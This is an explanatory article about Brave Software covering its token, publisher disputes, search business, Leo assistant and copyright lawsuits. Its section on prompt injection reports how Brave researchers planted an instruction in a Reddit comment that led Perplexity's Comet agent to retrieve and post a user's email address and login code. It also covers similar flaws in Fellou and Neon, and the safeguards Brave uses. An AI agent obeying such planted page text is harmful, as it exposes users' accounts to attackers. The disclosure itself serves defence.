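Brave first let users pay websites in Bitcoin, then created BAT on Ethereum, a network on which anybody can issue a token. On May 31, 2017, it sold 1 billion of the 1.5 billion tokens. The sale raised $35 million in 30 seconds (Ingram, 2017, *Startup Raises $35 Million in 30 Seconds With Crypto-Currency Offering*), so buyers paid about 3.5 cents a token. Bondy, who remembers the total as $36 million, wanted to buy some, but the sale ended while he was waiting for a page to load.

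Brave's *BAT Roadmap 4.0*, from July 2026, includes a sample screen that shows 68 BAT as worth $6.12, or nine cents each. The figures are illustrative, but if the rate was realistic, the tokens had gained about 150% in nine years.

The system may not need a token. Brave prices its advertising and collects its revenue in dollars, and it could in principle pay users in dollars too. Supporters can argue that a token makes tiny payments practical across borders and lets people give money without a bank watching. The privacy advantage shrinks when the exchange that holds a user's tokens asks for identification, which Brave warns may happen. The token did work very well as a way to finance Brave. Its sale raised about five times as much as investors had put into the company by the previous August, and Brave gave up no shares in return.

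### Newspapers, tips and referral codes

Eich's original plan went further than the notifications of 2019, as Brave would remove the ads on a publisher's page and put its own in some of the same spaces. According to Business Insider, publishers would get about 55% of the revenue, Brave 15%, the company supplying the ads 15%, and users 10 to 15%.

On April 7, 2016, seventeen members of the Newspaper Association of America demanded that Brave drop the plan. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Browser Brave Draws Fire from Major News Publishers* (2016) reported that the group included The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal and called the idea "blatantly illegal". In their letter, which the News Media Alliance (2016) posted, the publishers told Eich that the plan was no different from stealing their articles and publishing them on his own website.

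Brave replied that the newspapers had misunderstood what a browser does. It argued that a browser assembles a page for its user from many sources and is free to rearrange or omit pieces, as Apple's Safari does when it strips an article down to plain text. Brave also said its plan would pay publishers. Its argument about browsers is a good defence of blocking ads but a weaker defence of selling the emptied space, since Safari's reading mode doesn't put Apple's advertisements next to the article.

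The newspapers then asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to ban ad substitution and several other practices. The digital rights group EFF objected that some of the requests threatened privacy software in general, including its own tracker blocker.

By 2019 Brave was showing its advertisements in the browser instead of on publishers' pages, which answered the central charge. In theory this also left publishers worse off, because they lost the proposed 55% while Brave kept blocking their advertisements. A version of the complaint persists. PPC Land quotes Vishveshwar Jatain, who in 2026 called Brave's approach "the most brazenly parasitic monetization model on the modern internet", in a discussion about notifications that pop up while people read sites whose own advertisements Brave has removed. The New York Times and three other newspapers sued Brave that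 November, partly over its blocking.

The 2018 dispute began when Tom Scott, an English video presenter, discovered that Brave's users had been tipping him in tokens although he had never signed up. He hadn't received the tokens, and Brave didn't make clear to donors that he wasn't taking part. Brave probably wanted to recruit creators, who would have a reason to register if they heard that money was waiting. Brave responded by proposing that unregistered creators could be sent only free tokens from its own promotional pool, and said it was considering blocking such gifts by default. It later began returning unclaimed tips and marking creators who hadn't joined. Scott's objection was sound, and Brave more or less conceded it by making these changes.

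In June 2020 a user noticed that when someone typed the address of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Brave could add its own referral code to the end. The code earns Brave money when a visitor becomes a customer. Brave had done the same with the addresses of other cryptocurrency companies, and with suggestions that appeared when people searched for words such as "bitcoin". Eich called adding codes to typed addresses a mistake and said that such links would be off by default in future.

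The referral codes did not track users, because they identified only the company that sent a customer. But this episode damaged Eich's argument more than the other two. He had founded Brave on the idea that a browser should act only for its user, and to make money for Brave, the browser had quietly changed what users typed.

Arguments about Brave's defaults have continued. In September 2026, Sudhanshu K reported in *Did Brave auto-enable sponsored ads on your browser?* that a new "Enable Sponsored Ads" setting was already switched on. Users must join Brave Rewards to earn from ads, but some ads also appear to people who never joined. Since June 2026, Brave has sold Brave Origin, a version of the browser without the features that make the company money.

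### Where the money comes from

Brave had 8.7 million monthly users in late 2019 and 101 million in September 2025. The company's latest figure, from a press release, is more than 130 million for October 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *Brave Search queries gain 56% in a year to 2.7bn a month*, noticed that the same release gives 128.3 million further down. All these numbers come from Brave, which counts a signal that each installed browser sends once a day, so a person who uses Brave on a phone and a laptop presumably counts twice. Even so, the growth is too large and steady for double counting to explain.

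The revenue figures also come from Brave, and they are less complete because it is a private company that doesn't publish accounts. Brian Brown, its chief business officer, told The Information that Brave passed $100 million in annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) in early 2025. It had about 80 million users at the time, so that is roughly $1.25 per user per year. Schmetz told MediaPost in 2026 that search advertising revenue had grown fivefold during 2025 and that the company was profitable. In November 2026 Brave said its advertising revenue had grown 2.85 times in a year, but didn't give the starting figure.

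Brave makes most of its money from search, not from the notifications and tokens that made it unusual. It sells advertisements in its search results and charges other companies, many of them AI developers, to query its search index. Digiday's *Why big advertisers are buying Brave’s search ads* listed Amazon, Booking.com and Wayfair among the buyers in 2025. It also reported that because the browser blocks trackers, many advertisers can't easily tell whether an advertisement on Brave led to a sale. The largest have their own ways of measuring this, but mid-sized ones struggle. Schmetz estimated that Brave made money on 4% of searches, compared with nearly 18% for Google.

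Brave has shown that a browser can make $100 million a year from advertising and search without tracking its users across the web, which many people in advertising would have doubted in 2015. It has done much less for websites. More than 2 million sites and creators had registered by July 2026, up from 300,000 in 2019, but registering is free and doesn't show that a site or creator earns anything. Brave's transparency page counts the creators and lists the company's token purchases, but it doesn't give the total that creators have received. That total can't be large by publishing standards. In 2016 the newspapers said they spent $5 billion a year on journalism, and Brave's entire revenue in early 2025 was running at about a fiftieth of that.

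Brave is moving away from paying people for their attention. Under its 2026 roadmap, it will start phasing out notification ads by the end of the year. Users will still be able to earn BAT from other ads, but the new rewards will come mainly from shopping offers and purchases on a planned Brave payment card.

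## How did Brave move into AI, and what risks and lawsuits followed?

Brave's search engine, which now earns the company most of its money, came from Cliqz, a failed German company founded by Schmetz, Brave's advertising chief. The magazine publisher Hubert Burda Media was Cliqz's main owner and paid for much of the early work on the search engine. Cliqz spent years building it and a browser before closing in 2020. Some of its engineers continued working on the search engine under the name Tailcat, and in March 2021 Brave bought it and hired them. Other publishers are now suing over the search engine.

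Brave opened its search engine to the public in June 2021. That October, the search engine replaced Google as the default for new users of the Brave browser in the United States, Canada and Britain.

### An index of its own

Most alternatives to Google don't search the web themselves. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, for example, get most of their results from Microsoft's Bing. Brave also used Bing at first when its own results were thin, but stopped in April 2023. In a court complaint, Brave Software (2025) described itself as one of only three American companies, along with Google and Microsoft, to have built search technology at scale. It put its market share at less than 1% and Google's at nearly 90%. It also said the work had taken more than ten years, which must include the time at Cliqz, since Brave was less than ten years old.

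Because a search engine can't read the whole web for every query, a program called a crawler copies pages in advance, and the engine organizes the copies into a search index. Brave's index held 40 billion pages by February 2026, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). For each query, Brave finds the matching pages in the index, and an AI model picks the passage on each page that fits the query best. Brave shows a "snippet" of up to 300 characters from that passage under the link.

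In March 2023 Brave added the Summarizer to its search engine, which put a short AI-written answer above the results, with links to its sources. Longer answers followed in April 2024. In September 2025 Brave launched Ask Brave, which combines search with a chat so users can ask follow-up questions. By then Brave had also added an AI assistant, Leo, to its browser and was selling other companies access to its search index through the Search API, which opened in May 2023.

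### What happens to a question typed into Leo

Brave added its AI assistant, Leo, to its desktop browser in November 2023 and to its phone versions in 2024. Leo sits in a panel beside the web page. If a user asks it to summarize an article, the browser sends the page's text and the question to a server running a language model, which sends back an answer. Users don't need an account. Brave says that a proxy server removes the user's network address before the request reaches the model, and that the company doesn't keep the chats or train models on them.

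These are promises about how Brave will behave. The model needs readable text, so the company running an ordinary server could in principle read that text too. Users who don't want to rely on these promises can connect Leo to a model on their own computer, but that takes some skill and a fairly powerful machine.

In October 2026 Brave offered a technical safeguard for one of Leo's models, GLM 5.3 Flash. Sudhanshu K (2026) reported that the browser encrypts the chat on the user's device and sends it by Oblivious HTTP, which splits the delivery between two servers. The first, a relay, sees the user's network address but can't read the message, and the second receives the message without the address.

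The other part is a trusted execution environment, a processor that keeps the data it is working on encrypted in memory so that even the people who run the machine can't read it. The chip can also produce a signed record of the software it is running. A browser can check that record before it sends anything, which is why Brave says users can verify the privacy.

The safeguard covers only the GLM model. A user who switches Leo to any other model must again rely on Brave's promises and, where another company runs the model, on that company's too. Protected hardware is also weaker than the encryption in a messaging app, where no server needs to read the message. In 2025 academic researchers used cheap equipment to extract secrets from several makers' protected chips, although they needed physical access to the machines. Antipov (2026) concluded in *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический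 кайф*, a Russian article on the Leo feature, that there is still no absolute guarantee of privacy. The safeguard is still an improvement, because reading the chats would now require an attack on the hardware and not just a change of policy.

### Prompt injection and the rival browsers

Leo's panel mostly reads and writes text, while an AI browsing agent can also click, type and move between websites on the user's behalf. That exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text in a page or document as if it were an instruction from its user.

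When a user asks an agent to summarize a discussion page, the agent gives the language model both the request and the page's contents, and the model can't reliably distinguish the user's words from the page's. If a stranger has planted an instruction in a comment, the model may follow it. An ordinary browser stops one website from reading another's data, but that barrier doesn't help here because the agent is acting as the user, so it can read the user's email in one tab and type what it finds into another.

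In 2025, Brave's security researchers showed that Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, would follow instructions hidden in a web page. They hid an instruction in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarize the page. Without further input from the user, Comet looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from the user's mailbox and posted both as a reply to the comment, where an attacker could have used them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

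Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25 and published it on August 20. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. The company then told reporters that it had worked with Brave and solved the problem, but Brave added a note to its post saying that further tests had still found gaps. In October Brave's researchers reported that Comet could also pick up instructions from screenshot text too faint for a person to notice, and that another AI browser, Fellou, followed instructions on a page that the user had only asked it to open. They also reported a hidden-text flaw in Opera's Neon browser, which Opera fixed.

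Brave competes with all three companies and was preparing its own agent, so it stood to gain from making theirs look unsafe. But Perplexity didn't deny that the flaw had existed, and Brave described the attacks in enough detail for others to check them. Perplexity was also a paying customer of Brave, which had listed it that March among the AI companies using its Search API.

Brave released its own agent for testing in December 2025, but only in Nightly, the browser's experimental version, and only for people who switched it on. The main restriction is a separate profile without the cookies that keep the user logged in elsewhere, so a hijacked agent would not already be logged in to the user's email. A second model checks whether each proposed action fits what the user asked for. Brave keeps the raw text of web pages away from this checker to make it harder for a planted instruction to fool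 both models. The agent also can't open the browser's settings pages, unencrypted sites or sites listed as dangerous.

Brave acknowledged that none of this removes the risk. The separate profile probably helps most, because it limits the damage even when the model is fooled. It also makes the agent less useful, since many chores people want to hand over, such as answering email or paying a bill, require logging in. A user who logs in to accounts from the agent's profile loses much of the protection.

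### Selling the index to AI companies

A language model has no information about events after its training ended, so a chatbot asked about last night's election has to look up the answer. Brave's Search API lets it do that. The chatbot sends Brave a query, Brave returns links and passages from its index, and the model uses them to write an answer, a process developers call grounding. Novaknown gives the price as $5 per thousand searches.

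Few other companies could sell this. In March 2023, two months before Brave's Search API opened, Microsoft reportedly told makers of rival chatbots to stop using Bing's data. In August 2025, it closed its own search API to most customers. In its complaint, Brave named Cohere, Mistral AI, Perplexity and You.com as customers. The newspapers now suing Brave also list Anthropic and xAI.

Brave's search results show people one snippet for each site, but chatbots can receive up to five, including "alternate snippets for AI" that never appear on Brave's results pages.

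The business also complicates Brave's claims about privacy. Belfiore (2026), in *Brave vend son index aux IA*, asked what those claims are worth when a query reaches Brave through another company's chatbot. Brave may keep no record of who is asking, but the chatbot's maker follows its own privacy rules, and the user may not know that Brave is involved.

Brave has faced complaints about copyright since almost the start of its move into AI. In July 2023 the writer Alex Ivanovs accused Brave of selling copyrighted text for AI training. Brave replied that it "has the right to monetize and put terms of service on" its search output.

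### Brave against News Corp

On February 27, 2025, News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, sent a letter to Eich as Brave's chief executive. According to Insurance Journal's *News Corp. Sued by Google Search Engine Rival Brave Software* (2025), News Corp accused Brave of "widescale theft of intellectual property" and of selling the proceeds to some of the tech companies it publicly criticized. News Corp wanted payment for past use, a list of the AI companies that had obtained its articles, and the details needed to identify Brave's crawlers, and it gave Brave 14 days.

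Brave sued first, asking a federal court in San Francisco on March 12 to declare that it had not infringed any copyright. Its main argument was fair use, the rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

Brave Software argued that all four points favored it. It said that it copies articles to run a search engine, which News Corp doesn't do, and that news articles are largely factual, so copyright protects them less than it protects invented work. It also said that each snippet is, on average, less than 1% of the page it comes from, and that its links send readers to News Corp's sites. Brave added that every search engine has to copy pages, so a ruling against it would leave search to Google and Microsoft, the only companies rich enough to pay everybody.

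The two sides dropped the case in June 2025, when it had barely begun, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Brave Software, News Corp. voluntarily dismiss case* (2025). The dismissal was without prejudice, which left Brave free to sue again, and it did so on May 19, 2026, after talks failed. This was a new case with its own number, though Stempel (2026), reporting for Reuters, called it a revised complaint.

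News Corp gave its side in *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026), filed on July 21. It alleges that it spent more than a year negotiating and believed it had a deal when Brave walked away. It also denies that it ever objected to ordinary search, which it describes as a snippet of about 50 words and a link. It says it objected to Brave hiding its crawler and selling AI companies up to about 250 words of an article. News Corp asked for an injunction and damages of up to $150,000 per infringement.

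The two descriptions of the snippets are consistent. Five snippets of 300 characters total 1,500 characters, or about 250 words. Brave's "less than 1%" is an average over all kinds of pages, and it implies a typical page of about 5,000 words. Few news stories are that long. In a 1,300-word story, one snippet is about 4% of the text and five are nearly 20%.

News Corp had a stronger argument about the market for its work. Tani (2026), in *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement*, put the company's licensing deals at $250 million with OpenAI and $50 million a year with Meta. If AI companies pay that much for articles, a middleman that supplies them for half a cent a search could plausibly cost News Corp sales. Brave had argued in its complaint that publishers license their articles for training models, whereas Brave helps a finished model look things up. But Brave's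 own marketing undercuts this argument. When it launched AI Grounding in August 2025, it listed training models among the uses, and some of its plans let customers store what they receive.

### The New York Times and three other papers

On November 2, 2026, The New York Times sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan. The New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel filed a second suit there the same day. *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the two complaints share most of their language, including a description of Brave as both a burglar and "an AI 'fence'".

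The newspapers' most damaging allegation is about how much text Brave hands over. The Times says it tested the API on one of its own stories and got back 1,291 of the 1,295 words. The other papers say Brave's AI answers reproduced more than 1,200 words of a Chicago Tribune article. In its March 2025 complaint, Brave had told the court in San Francisco that its search results never provide the full text of a page. Brave's statement and the newspapers' claims could both be true if the newspapers tested a newer product, since AI Grounding came out five months after that complaint. But Brave's defence, based on 300-character snippets, would not cover what the Times describes. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Google could scan millions of books for a searchable database, but Google showed searchers only short extracts.

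The newspapers also say they have no practical way to refuse Brave's crawler. A website can turn away a crawler by naming it in a file called robots.txt, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* that Brave has never published a name for its crawler. Brave doesn't dispute this. It explains on its help pages that many sites admit only Google, so a crawler identified as Brave's would be shut out of much of the web. Brave says it doesn't crawl any page that is off limits to Google's crawler.

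This is a reasonable answer for search, where a newcomer would struggle to enter the market. It is a weaker answer for the API, because a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of Brave's sales to AI companies also has to disappear from Google, which isn't practical for any newspaper. Brave could answer much of the objection by letting sites opt out of the API while staying in its search results. A Times spokesperson said the paper had repeatedly asked Brave to stop using its journalism and that Brave had ignored the requests.

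The papers also make two claims about the browser. They say that Brave breaks the federal law against defeating technical locks by offering a setting that gets readers around paywalls, and that it unjustly enriches itself by blocking their advertisements and selling its own. The advertising claim doesn't depend on copying, so Brave could lose it even if it wins on fair use.

Brave said in 2025 that it never collects pages that are available only behind a paywall, yet its index contains paywalled articles. Novaknown offers an explanation consistent with both facts. Many newspapers let search crawlers read articles that human visitors must pay for, so that the articles show up in search results, and Brave's crawler may get access in the same way. However, the newspapers allow this for search engines and are unlikely to have meant to supply chatbots.

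The possible damages are far beyond what Brave could pay, and none of the AI companies that bought the text is a defendant. The law allows up to $150,000 for each work a defendant willfully infringes. The Daily News, the Tribune and the Sentinel list more than 2 million articles, which gives a theoretical maximum of $300 billion. But they registered their copyrights by issue, and if the court counted each of the roughly 32,500 issues as one work, the maximum would be about $4.9 billion. Real awards are usually much lower, and the papers would have to prove that Brave copied each work. Still, Brave's revenue is only a little over $100 million a year, so even a small fraction of the lower figure could put the company out of business.

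Brave had not answered either complaint in court when Rijo wrote about them on November 3, so its filings in the earlier dispute with News Corp remain the fullest statement of its defence. In a filing on December 2, 2026, Brave and News Corp dismissed all their claims against each other, this time with prejudice, so neither can bring them again. *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026) reported that they did not disclose the terms. The court never ruled on fair use, so the dismissal sets no precedent for the newspapers' cases. If Brave agreed to pay for a licence, the four papers would have good reason to want to see it, because it would support their argument that Brave's use of news articles has a market price.
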